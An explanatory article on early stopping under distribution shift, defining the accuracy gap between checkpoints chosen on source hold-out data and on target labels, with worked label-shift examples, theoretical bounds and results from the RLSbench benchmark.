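# Early stopping under distribution shift: choosing a checkpoint on source hold-out data or on target data, and the accuracy gap between the two

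## What does it mean to choose an early-stopping point when the data will shift?

Early stopping means using a machine-learning model saved partway through training instead of the one produced by the last step. At each training step, an algorithm compares a neural network's predictions on a few labelled examples with the correct answers, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to reduce the error. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a run may last a few epochs or thousands. Each copy of the parameters saved during a run is a checkpoint, and the run's checkpoints, in order, form a trajectory. Every checkpoint is a working model, so someone has to decide which one to use.

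### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually decide when to stop training by using examples that the network did not learn from. They split their labelled data into three parts. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the role of each part for hospital applications. Developers use the training set to fit the parameters, and the validation set to monitor progress and guard against overfitting during training. They use the test set only after training, to estimate performance on unseen data. If they use it repeatedly while still changing the model, the estimate will be too optimistic.

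The last checkpoint may not be the best one because the network can overfit. Early in a run, it learns patterns that hold generally, such as the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves on a chest X-ray. Accuracy, the share of examples that the model labels correctly, rises on both the training set and the validation set. Later, the network can still reduce its training error by fitting peculiarities of the training examples, such as a wrong label or a mark that happens to appear on several of the pneumonia X-rays. These peculiarities do not help with new patients and can mislead the model, so validation accuracy levels off or falls while training accuracy keeps rising. The natural checkpoint to keep is then the one with the highest validation accuracy.

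In real training runs, validation accuracy jitters from one epoch to the next, so a dip may or may not be the start of overfitting. Deep networks also fit the classical account badly. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, modern classifiers can typically fit every training example perfectly, even when there are millions of them. The classical account would class such models as extremely over-complex. Whether a model appears to be overfitting also depends on the metric. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which validation loss, a graded penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, rose while validation accuracy held steady or improved, because a few examples with very large losses dominated the average.

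An early-stopping point is the checkpoint a developer keeps, whether through post-hoc selection or patience-based early stopping. In post-hoc selection, training runs to its planned end and the developer keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. In patience-based early stopping, training halts once the score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. Apicella and colleagues used a patience of 20 epochs for runs of up to 20,000 epochs. Patience-based stopping saves computing time, but a temporary dip in the score can end the run before it produces a better checkpoint.

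### When the source and the target differ

All of this assumes that the validation examples resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Often they do not. The source distribution is the one from which the labelled training data come, and the target distribution is the one on which people will use the model. Write x for an input (an X-ray) and y for its label (pneumonia or not). A distribution gives every pair a probability p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

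p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first form combines how common each input is with how likely each label is for that input. The second combines how common each label is with how likely each input is for that label.

No method can work if everything may change at once. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case, in which the photographs stay the same but every "cat" is now labelled "dog" and every "dog" is labelled "cat". Nobody could detect this change from unlabelled photographs. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what stays fixed.

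**Covariate shift** means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast or sharpness, but the patients have the same diseases as before. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classes a change of scanner as covariate shift, but this is an approximation. Castro and colleagues put scanner changes in a separate category, "acquisition shift", because the scanner alters how an image records the patient's anatomy. If the new scanner blurs fine detail, the same grey patch may no longer imply the same probability of disease, in which case p(y|x) has changed too.

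**Label shift** means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its data have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but an ambiguous symptom such as a cough is a much stronger sign of it during an epidemic than in summer. A classifier with the summer rate built into it will therefore tend to underestimate the probability of pneumonia.

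**Relaxed label shift** lets p(y) change freely and lets p(x|y) change within limits. The term comes from *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), which measured at scale the accuracy lost by choosing checkpoints on source data. In their example, COVID-19, the share of positive patients rose and fell while treatment protocols and the ages of the people infected changed and the virus mutated. Formally, for every class y, a chosen distance between the source and target p(x|y) must stay below a small number ε. Garg and colleagues concede that this bound is hard to verify with finite data. They rely instead on natural differences between existing datasets, so in practice the term describes a family of benchmarks more than a condition that anyone has checked.

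Distinguishing between kinds of shift matters because a remedy for one can do damage under another. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's outputs for a change in disease frequency may badly degrade its calibration (the match between its predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) if the shift was really caused by a new scanner.

The choice of stopping point depends on what data the developer has, as well as on the kind of shift. A domain is one setting that generates data, such as one hospital or one position of a phone on the body. In domain generalization, the developer has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, give the example of a model that learns from cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs and must then recognise dogs in photographs.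 In their experiments, they train on smartphone motion-sensor data from all datasets, or all body positions, except one, and test on the one left out. This can work only if the target shares some structure with the sources, and methods differ in what they assume that structure to be.

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The hospital has January's X-rays but not yet the diagnoses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, consider domain generalization closer to real prediction problems, where the differences between training and test data are unforeseen. That seems right for a product shipped to unknown users, but less so for a hospital, which can easily collect its own images. In both adaptation and generalization, the developer has to pick a checkpoint without target labels.

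### The two choices and the gap between them

Suppose that a run leaves checkpoints numbered t = 1, 2, …, n. Let A_S(t) be the accuracy of checkpoint t on source examples held out from training, and A_T(t) its accuracy on labelled target examples. Source hold-out validation keeps the checkpoint s that maximises A_S. Oracle target validation keeps the checkpoint o that maximises A_T; an "oracle" here is a hypothetical chooser with information that the real one lacks. The selection gap is

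G = A_T(o) − A_T(s)

Both terms in G are target accuracies, and both checkpoints come from the same run, so the network, training data and training method are the same and only the choice of checkpoint differs. G cannot be negative, because no checkpoint in the run has higher accuracy than o on the target examples, and it is zero when s matches o's accuracy on them. If several checkpoints tie for the best source accuracy, a fixed rule has to break the tie, and G may depend on that rule.

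G is measured in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is an absolute difference of 0.01 in accuracy. If the oracle's checkpoint scores 80% on the target and the source-chosen one scores 76%, G is 4 pp. Some studies divide by the best score instead, which gives a relative gap of 5% in this example. Apicella and colleagues use this relative measure to compare the test score of the checkpoint chosen on validation data with the best test score in the run. They find gaps even without distribution shift, since the validation and test sets are different finite samples and their best epochs may differ. A small positive G under shift therefore does not prove that the shift caused it.

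The accuracy drop, A_S(s) − A_T(s), is better known than G. It is 32 percentage points (pp) for a model that scores 92% in the laboratory and 60% in the clinic. The drop measures how one checkpoint's accuracy changes between two distributions, whereas G is the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints on the same distribution. Either can be large while the other is zero, as two invented runs show. In the first, a new scanner lowers every checkpoint's accuracy by the same 32 pp.

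| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | 56% |
| 3 | 92% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 58% |

Checkpoint 3 is best on both distributions, so s = o = 3. The drop is 32 pp and G is zero.

The second run involves pure label shift. Half of the source X-rays show pneumonia, but only a tenth of the target X-rays do. As Lipton and colleagues prove, a fixed classifier's accuracy within each class does not change under label shift, so its target accuracy is the average of the two class accuracies, weighted by the target class proportions.

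| Checkpoint | Accuracy on healthy patients | Accuracy on pneumonia patients | Source accuracy (half and half) | Target accuracy (nine to one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 96% | 70% | 83.0% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 85% | 85% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82% | 86% | 84.0% | 82.4% |

Source validation keeps checkpoint 3, which scores 85% on both distributions, so the drop is zero. The oracle keeps checkpoint 2, and G is 8.4 pp. A developer who watched only the drop would find the model exactly as accurate in the clinic as in the laboratory, and would have no reason to suspect that a better checkpoint was sitting on the disk. (Whether it is better in a sense that matters to patients is another question, since checkpoint 2 misses twice as many pneumonias. Accuracy does not register that.)

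A little algebra connects the two quantities:

accuracy drop = [A_S(s) − A_T(o)] + G

The bracket is the part of the drop that would remain even if the developer chose the best checkpoint from this trajectory. In the first run it is the full 32 pp, and only different training or different data could reduce it. In the second run it is −8.4 pp, and G cancels it.

### Why the oracle is only a measuring device

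Computing G requires target labels, which are normally missing at deployment. Dive into Deep Learning notes that nobody sees the labels of examples in the wild without investing in a complex system to annotate them in real time. Researchers can compute A_T(o) because their benchmark datasets include labels for every domain, and they withhold the target labels from training and use them afterwards. No rule for picking a checkpoint from that trajectory can score higher than A_T(o) on the same target examples.

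A developer with plenty of target labels would have better uses for them than picking a checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that one could train on them, and they do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods. Garg and colleagues complain that many adaptation methods, though nominally free of target labels, use target validation performance for model selection and tuning. Accuracy published on that basis includes some unknown part of G, which a user without target labels will not get.

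### One run or many

Choosing a checkpoint means comparing moments of one training run, while choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before a run begins, means comparing whole runs. One such setting is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Researchers often call both choices "model selection", and in practice the first is a step within the second. Napoli and Borin train each model for 10,000 steps and evaluate it every 100, which gives about a hundred candidates per run. They keep the one with the highest mean accuracy across the source validation sets. They then choose among learning rates and other settings by averaging the validation accuracy of three runs that differ in their random starting conditions.

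The selection gap G concerns the choice of checkpoint within one run, and some experiments isolate that choice better than others. Garg and colleagues tune the learning rate and regularisation strength once, on source data, and keep them fixed across methods. Their oracle results then change the stopping point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's oracle compares only the final checkpoints of 20 runs with different hyperparameters, so its advantage comes from choosing among runs. Their results are still relevant to early stopping, because the same source score is usually used to choose both runs and checkpoints, and a score that ranks runs wrongly for the target may well rank checkpoints wrongly too. But the size of the advantage doesn't carry over, because two runs with different learning rates can end in very different models, while neighbouring checkpoints of one run are often nearly the same.

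## Why can the best checkpoint on source data be the wrong one for the target, and why does the gap grow?

A shift can make every checkpoint worse without creating a selection gap. The gap appears only if some checkpoints suffer more than others. Let D(t) = A_S(t) − A_T(t) be the accuracy drop of checkpoint t. Since s has the best source accuracy in the run, A_S(s) − A_S(o) is never negative, so adding it to G gives an upper bound:

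G = A_T(o) − A_T(s) ≤ [A_S(s) − A_T(s)] − [A_S(o) − A_T(o)] = D(s) − D(o)

A drop that all checkpoints share cancels out of the right-hand side. This is why the new scanner that took 32 pp off every checkpoint left G at zero. For G to be positive, s must lose more accuracy than o, and the difference must also outweigh the lead that s had on the source:

G = D(s) − D(o) − [A_S(s) − A_S(o)]

Suppose s, the checkpoint chosen on source data, scores 90% on the source and 80% on the target, while o, the one chosen on target data, scores 89% and 83%. Their accuracy drops by 10 and 6 percentage points (pp), and s leads by 1 pp on the source, so the gap on the target is G = 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 pp. Near-ties on the source are therefore risky, because a small difference in the drops can reverse the checkpoints' ranking on the target.

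### A bound from the distance between the distributions

How large can the difference in drops be? One answer uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The examples that checkpoint t labels correctly form such an event. Its probability is A_S(t) under the source distribution and A_T(t) under the target distribution, so the drop of any checkpoint lies between −TV and +TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of (x, y). Hence

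G ≤ D(s) − D(o) ≤ 2 TV

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the source is half daytime and half night-time photographs, and one checkpoint is right on all the daytime photographs and no others, while another is right on only the night-time ones. They tie at 50%, and the tie-breaking rule keeps the daytime checkpoint. If the target contains only night-time photographs, TV is 0.5 and G is 100 pp.

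This is similar to, but simpler than, older results about training on one distribution and predicting on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's target error by the sum of its source error, twice the total variation distance between the source and target inputs, and the difference between the two labelling rules. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, slides from a short course on transfer learning, use the same reasoning to compare the classifier with the lowest error on a source sample to an oracle, the best classifier in its class. The
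first classifier's target error is higher by at most twice the total variation distance, plus twice the average difference between the labelling rules, plus a sampling term that shrinks as the source sample grows.

In practice the bound is very loose. Ben-David and colleagues point out that total variation takes the worst case over every measurable set of inputs, including sets on which no classifier in the class would make its mistakes. It also can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a divergence that covers only sets where two classifiers from the class disagree. The same idea gives a much tighter bound for one training run. A hundred checkpoints form only 4,950 pairs, and G cannot exceed the share of target examples on which s and o disagree. If two neighbouring checkpoints give the same answer on 99% of target examples, their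 accuracy can differ by at most 1 pp, however far the target is from the source.

### A worked example with label shift

A checkpoint's recall for a class is the share of that class's examples that it labels correctly. In an invented training run of a two-class classifier, recall for class 0 keeps rising while recall for class 1 falls.

| Checkpoint | Recall, class 0 | Recall, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
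| Epoch 5 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Epoch 10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Epoch 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Epoch 40 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

As in the earlier X-ray example, pure label shift doesn't change these recalls, only their weights in the overall accuracy. Let q be the share of examples in class 0. The classes are equally common in the source data, so source validation selects epoch 20.

| Share of class 0 in the target | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 (kept) | Epoch 40 | G |
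|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 6.0 pp |
| 10% | 84.4% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 72.4% | 3.4 pp |
| 20% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 74.8% | 1.6 pp |
| 50% (as in the source) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 74.8% | 82.6% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 0 |
| 80% | 73.2% | 82.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 1.2 pp |
| 90% | 71.6% | 82.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% | 2.6 pp |
| 100% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 4.0 pp |

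As class 0 becomes more common in the target, G stays at zero at first because epoch 20 starts with a 3 pp lead over epoch 40 on the source. That lead shrinks until the two are equally accurate, when class 0 makes up about 71% of the target. Beyond that point, G grows by 1.4 pp for every 10 pp increase in class 0's share. The accuracy of the kept checkpoint, epoch 20, rises throughout the shift, from 85% to 90%.

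The total variation distance at q = 0.8 is 0.3, which gives a bound of 60 pp. The bound from the drops is much closer to the true G of 1.2 pp. Epoch 20 gains 3.0 pp from source to target and epoch 40 gains 7.2 pp, so D(s) − D(o) is 4.2 pp.

The direction of the shift matters too. A target with 20% of class 0 is exactly as far from the source as one with 80%, but it costs 1.6 pp instead of 1.2. With 10% of class 0 the best checkpoint is epoch 5, and the gap begins to grow more than twice as fast as before. The developer should have stopped earlier for these targets and later for the others. No general rule such as "train a little less if you expect a shift" would have helped in both cases. (A developer who knew the target's class proportions could reweight the source recalls and find the right epoch without any target labels.)

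*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives a geometric version of this. It plots classifiers by their false positive rate (here, one minus the recall for class 0) and their true positive rate (the recall for class 1). A classifier can be the best for some conditions only if it lies on the upper-left edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. All four checkpoints lie on that edge, so each is the oracle's choice for some range of class proportions. A checkpoint with recalls of 0.91 and 0.74 would lie inside the hull. At every value of q, either epoch 20 or epoch 40 would beat it, so a developer who expected pure label shift could safely delete it.

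### Why the gap grows along a straight line

The pattern in the table (flat, then rising, then rising faster) does not depend on the numbers. Fix a trajectory and let the target distribution Q vary. The accuracy of a checkpoint, A_Q(t), is linear in Q. If 30% of the target examples come from one distribution and 70% from another, accuracy is the same 30:70 mixture of the two accuracies. The gap is

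G(Q) = max over t of A_Q(t) − A_Q(s)

The checkpoint s depends only on the source, so it stays the same as Q varies. A maximum of linear functions is convex (its graph bends upwards), and it stays convex after subtracting a linear function, so G is convex in Q. G is never negative, and it is zero when Q is the source distribution.

These properties settle what happens on a straight line away from the source. Let the target contain a share λ of examples from some new distribution and a share 1 − λ from the source, and write G(λ) for the gap. If 0 < a < b ≤ 1, the point a lies on the line between 0 and b, and convexity gives

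G(a) ≤ (1 − a/b) G(0) + (a/b) G(b) = (a/b) G(b) ≤ G(b)

So the gap cannot shrink as λ increases. The middle step also implies that the gap grows at least in proportion to λ, so doubling the share of new examples at least doubles any existing gap. In the example, raising the share of class 0 from 75% to 100% doubles the distance from the source and raises G from 0.5 to 4.0 pp.

Suppose checkpoint t is less accurate than s by m on the source and more accurate by g on the new distribution. Then t overtakes s once the data has shifted a fraction λ = m/(m + g) of the way from the source to the new distribution. For epoch 40, with a target of pure class 0, m is 3 pp and g is 4 pp, so the two checkpoints are equally accurate three-sevenths of the way from equal classes to pure class 0. At that point class 0 makes up 71% of the data, the same figure found above.

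The same algebra covers covariate shift, with regions of the input space in place of classes. For example, the regions could be daytime and night-time photographs, with the mix of photographs within each region staying the same. Each checkpoint then has a fixed accuracy in each region, and its overall accuracy is the average weighted by how common the regions are. If the four checkpoints had daytime accuracies of 0.70, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.94 and night-time accuracies of 0.86, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.70, the table of accuracies would be the same. The argument also holds when each region is a single input. Since p(y|x) is fixed, each checkpoint has a fixed probability of being right at each x, and the shift changes only how often each x occurs.

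Under label shift, source validation data is enough to estimate a checkpoint's recall on each class, as long as the source contains both classes. But under covariate shift, the target may contain inputs that never occur in the source, and source validation then gives no estimate of how the checkpoints behave on them.

### Where the argument stops

The result holds for mixtures, but many shifts that people would call "increasing" are not mixtures. When a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time, the share of images from new scanners rises while each kind of image stays the same, so the image distribution moves along a straight line. When a single scanner drifts slowly out of calibration, its images after two years are not a blend of the original images and those after four years, and the gap could rise and then fall. Convexity also does not determine which of two targets has the larger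 gap when they lie in different directions from the source. If a benchmark draws its target class proportions at random, as Garg and colleagues do, a severe shift can have a smaller gap than a mild one.

The argument also assumes that s is truly the best checkpoint on the source. Developers choose it from a finite validation set. On 1,000 examples, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 pp, enough to reverse many close contests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove a guarantee for this step. Suppose that the validation examples are independent draws from the source and played no part in producing the trajectory. With T checkpoints, n validation examples from one source domain and probability at least 1 − α, the checkpoint with the best validation score has a true source accuracy within 2r of the best available,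 where

r = 100 √( ln(2T/α) / (2n) ) percentage points

The bound on the gap becomes G ≤ D(s) − D(o) + 2r. For 51 checkpoints, the number in each of their runs, and 95% confidence, 2r is 12.3 pp with 1,000 examples and 3.9 pp with 10,000. These figures are pessimistic because the formula allows for an unlucky error on any checkpoint and does not account for all checkpoints being evaluated on the same examples.

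Noise also means that G can start above zero and shrink as the shift grows. If an unlucky validation set led the developer to keep epoch 10 in the example, G would be 2 pp with no shift. Moving to a target with 30% of class 0 would then reduce G to zero, because epoch 10 is the best checkpoint there.

The convexity argument also assumes that the trajectory stays fixed while the target varies. Domain adaptation methods break this assumption because they train on unlabelled target data. Self-training, for example, labels target examples with the model's own predictions and then trains on them as if the labels were correct. If the target's class proportions change, the pseudo-labels change, and so does every later checkpoint. Each target then has its own trajectory and its own s, so comparing two targets means comparing two sets of models. Convexity doesn't predict how the gap will differ between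 them, so it has to be measured. Garg and colleagues' benchmark can be used to test whether the gap grows with shift severity.

### Why checkpoints differ: gradient flow in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to show why checkpoints differ. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and training reduces the squared error on n examples. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. This gives an exact solution for the weights at every time t, and early stopping means using the weights at a finite t.

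The solution splits into separate directions in the space of inputs. Along direction i, let s_i be the variance of the training inputs, b_i the true coefficient and τ_i the variance of the target inputs. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. Ali and colleagues derive the expected error for test inputs with any covariance. If the training and target inputs vary along the same directions, their formula reduces to

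R(t) = Σ τ_i [ b_i² e^(−2 s_i t) + (σ²/n) (1 − e^(−s_i t))² / s_i ]

(This leaves out the label noise on new examples, which no model can predict.) The first term in the bracket is the signal that the model hasn't yet learned, and it falls with time. The second is the noise that the model has absorbed from the training labels, and it rises. Each bracket is therefore U-shaped, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best stopping time for that direction:

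t_i = (1/s_i) ln(1 + n s_i b_i² / σ²)

A model quickly learns the directions in which the training inputs vary a lot, and these tend to reach their best point early. A higher signal-to-noise ratio delays that point, but only logarithmically. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) reports the same logarithmic growth for the best stopping time of the whole model, and gives the intuition that better data need less regularisation. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) uses the same account, treating test error over time as a sum of exponentially decaying modes, and finds that noisier data call for earlier stopping.

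The bracketed terms depend only on training. The target enters through the weights τ_i, which set how much each direction counts. Because a single stopping time applies to all directions, the best choice is a compromise between them that changes with the target.

In an example with two directions, the first has training variance 1 and a signal, s_i b_i², of three times σ²/n. The second has training variance 0.2 and a signal equal to σ²/n. Their best stopping times are ln 4 ≈ 1.4 and 5 ln 2 ≈ 3.5. On the source, where τ_i = s_i, the total error is lowest at about t = 1.8. If the target inputs have four times as much variance along the second direction, the target error is lowest at about t = 3.0, and stopping at 1.8 makes it 5.6% higher than that minimum. The target error is linear in the weights τ_i, so the convexity argument applies to squared error as well, and the extra error cannot shrink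 as the target variance along the second direction rises further.

A shift in the weights is harmless if all directions share the same best setting. Ridge regression, which limits overfitting with a penalty λ on large coefficients, behaves much like gradient flow stopped at t = 1/λ. Ali and colleagues prove that the flow's error in estimating the coefficients is never more than 1.69 times ridge's at the matching penalty. They also show that if the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the best ridge penalty is the same for every covariance of the test inputs. This isn't true of the best stopping time, because t_i still depends on s_i. If the coefficients do have preferred directions, the best ridge penalty can also change with the test inputs. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, consider training inputs that vary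 equally in all directions. The best penalty on the source is then positive. But with more features than training examples, and a target that varies most where the signal is strong, the best penalty for the target can be negative. A zero penalty corresponds to training forever, so a negative one corresponds to more fitting than any stopping time can provide.

*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) identifies cases where selecting on source data also gives the best model for the target. In one, the source inputs spread evenly over a subspace, the target inputs spread evenly over another, and one subspace contains the other. With plentiful training data, changing the ridge penalty only rescales all the learned coefficients by the same factor, and the same scale is best for both distributions. If the target has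 directions that the source lacks, the model never learns them, but they add the same error at every penalty and so don't change which penalty is best.

Neural networks are not linear, and squared error does not convert into percentage points of accuracy. Still, Heckel and Yilmaz found a similar pattern in two image classifiers in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020). In a five-layer network trained on images with 20% of the labels randomised, the early layers learned faster than the final one, and test error fell, rose and fell again. They attribute this to overlapping U-shaped curves with minima at different times. Adjusting the layers' step sizes removed the second fall and improved the best checkpoint.

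In the linear case, Heckel and Yilmaz derive step sizes that make all the directions reach their minima at the same time. They did this to lower error on the training distribution, but the same step sizes would also remove the selection gap for any target that only reweights the directions, because one stopping time would be best for every direction. Choosing these step sizes requires knowing the signal and the noise along each direction.

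### No rule based on source data is always right

Using source data more cleverly cannot avoid the problem for every possible target. Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues considers a fixed set of source observations and a finite trajectory in which at least two checkpoints give different predictions for some input. If the target distribution can be anything, no selector that uses only the source data and the trajectory can pick, with probability one, a checkpoint with the best target accuracy for every target.

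The proof uses two targets. Every example in both is the input x, labeled with a's prediction in the first target and b's in the second. Because a and b disagree on x, no checkpoint can be right on both targets. The selector uses no target data, so it chooses in the same way for both. Even if it chooses at random, its probabilities of picking a correct checkpoint for the two targets add up to at most one. It therefore fails at least half the time on at least one of them. Since a failure means 0% accuracy instead of 100%, its expected gap on that target is at least 50 pp.

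These targets are unrealistic, since no hospital sees one X-ray over and over, but the same logic holds in milder settings. In the recall example, epoch 40 is best if the target is all class 0, and epoch 5 is best if it is all class 1. Both are pure label shifts, and you can't tell from source data which one will occur. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) had already asked, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, what must be assumed about the relation between the source and target distributions for learning under shift to succeed.

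The proposition rules out a guarantee for all targets, but it doesn't establish how often source validation fails on the targets that people actually meet. Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which the source ranking does carry over. Each checkpoint's target accuracy can be written as an increasing function of its source accuracy plus a residual. One checkpoint's lead over another survives the shift if the difference between their values of that function is larger than the greatest difference between any two residuals. In the simplest case, the function leaves source accuracy unchanged and the residual is −D(t), so a lead survives whenever it exceeds the largest difference between the checkpoints' drops. A developer without target labels cannot check this, but can judge whether it is plausible. A 5 pp lead on a mild shift is probably safe, while a 0.2 pp lead is little reason to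 prefer one checkpoint to another.

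## How large is the gap when class proportions shift?

In the largest experiment on this question, choosing checkpoints on source data instead of target data lowered target accuracy by about 2 percentage points on images, about 8 on tabular data and about 2 on text. Garg and colleagues measured these gaps with RLSbench, their benchmark for relaxed label shift, in which class proportions change freely and the examples within each class also change somewhat. The gap on text became negligible once they applied two corrections for the new class proportions. The gaps on images and tabular data remained, and they grew as the shift became more severe.

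### What they trained

RLSbench has 14 datasets, each with more than one domain. The data include satellite photographs, tissue slides, product reviews, online comments, census records and hospital readmissions. Together, the datasets give 56 pairs of source and target domains.

Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods. The simplest is source-only training, which ignores the target data. The other methods use unlabelled target examples in one of three ways:

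- **Domain alignment** trains the network to produce internal features from which a second network cannot tell source and target examples apart.
- **Self-training** uses the model's own predictions on target examples as labels.
- **Test-time adaptation** adjusts a model that has already finished training on the source. One such method only passes target examples through the network to update the averages with which it normalises its internal signals.

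Because the hyperparameters come from source data even for the oracle results, the comparison comes close to isolating the selection gap G.

### How the severity scale works

The datasets already differ between domains in how each class looks. To change the class proportions as well, Garg and colleagues draw new target proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has one parameter per class. They set each parameter to the class's original share of the target data times a multiplier γ of 10, 3, 1 or 0.5:

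new proportions ~ Dirichlet(γp₁, γp₂, …, γp_K)

The average draw equals the original proportions at every multiplier γ, but a smaller multiplier gives more extreme draws. If class i has an original share of p_i, the variance of its new share is p_i(1 − p_i)/(γ + 1).

One way to sample from a Dirichlet distribution is to draw a number for each class from a gamma distribution with that class's parameter, then divide each number by their total. The table applies this method to three classes that were equally common at first. To make the rows comparable, each row uses the same percentiles of the classes' gamma distributions instead of random draws, with the 20th percentile for class A, the median for B and the 80th percentile for C.

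| Multiplier | Class A | Class B | Class C | Total variation distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 32% | 49% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 9% | 27% | 64% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1% | 15% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 5% | 95% | 0.62 |

At a multiplier of 10, the classes become unequal but all remain common, and any given class makes up less than 1% of the target in fewer than one in 40,000 draws. At 0.5, one class usually dominates and another may nearly disappear, and any given class falls below 1% in about a third of draws.

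A fifth condition keeps the original target proportions. Five conditions with two random seeds each turn the 56 pairs into 560.

The same multiplier γ produces a more severe shift on a dataset with more classes, because the parameters in the formula above add up to γ however many classes there are. This matters when averaging results over datasets. With 100 equally common classes and a multiplier of 10, the chance that two random target examples share a class is 10% on average, the same as if only ten equally common classes were left. A shift labelled "mild" on this scale is therefore mild for a dataset with two classes but not for CIFAR-100, a benchmark dataset of images in 100 classes.

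### The two corrections

Many adaptation methods fail when class proportions change. Suppose that half of the source images are cats and half are dogs, while 90% of the target images are cats. If domain alignment makes the two feature distributions match perfectly, at least 40% of the target images must be cats whose features fall where the source dogs are. In self-training, if the model overpredicts the common class, training on its pseudo-labels can strengthen that error.

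Garg and colleagues propose two corrections that work with most of the methods. The first, resampling, acts during training:

1. At each epoch, the current model labels the unlabelled target examples.
2. The training procedure draws source examples so that every true class appears equally often.
3. It draws target examples so that every predicted class appears equally often.
4. The adaptation method then trains on these balanced samples as usual.

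If the model labels 900 of 1,000 target images as cats and 100 as dogs, balancing the classes means sampling each supposed dog nine times as often as each supposed cat. The balance is only approximate because some of the labels are wrong.

The second correction, reweighting, acts on the finished classifier. It needs an estimate of the target's class proportions, which the researchers obtain in three ways. The baseline averages the classifier's predictions on the target. A second estimator, RLLS, is a regularised version of the method by Lipton and colleagues, which corrects for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 for class 0 and 0.80 for class 1 on source hold-out data. If class 0 makes up a share q of the target, the classifier should predict class 0 for a share 0.90q + 0.20(1 − q) of the target examples. If it does so for 76% of them, q is 80%.

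The third estimator uses maximum likelihood. It starts from the source proportions, adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match them, averages the adjusted probabilities over the target examples to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions settle. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. In its experiments, maximum likelihood was more accurate than RLLS and the method RLLS builds on, provided that the classifier's probabilities were first calibrated with a method that also corrects bias towards particular classes.

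For each example, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each class by the class's estimated target share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a classifier trained on two balanced classes gives an example probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the target shares are 10% and 90%, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. Rescaling gives 0.14 and 0.86, so the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

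When class proportions shifted by a large amount, the two corrections often improved the existing methods by 2 to 10 percentage points. They changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points when the proportions did not shift.

### The measured gaps

Garg and colleagues compared the two selection rules at each severity, separately for images, tables and text.

| Data | Approximate selection gap | As severity rises |
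|---|---|---|
| Images | 2 pp | Grows for all methods |
| Tables | 8 pp | Grows for all methods |
| Text, without the corrections | 2 pp | |
| Text, with both corrections | Negligible | Nearly constant |

On their poster for the benchmark, Garg and colleagues list the growth with severity as one of their main takeaways.

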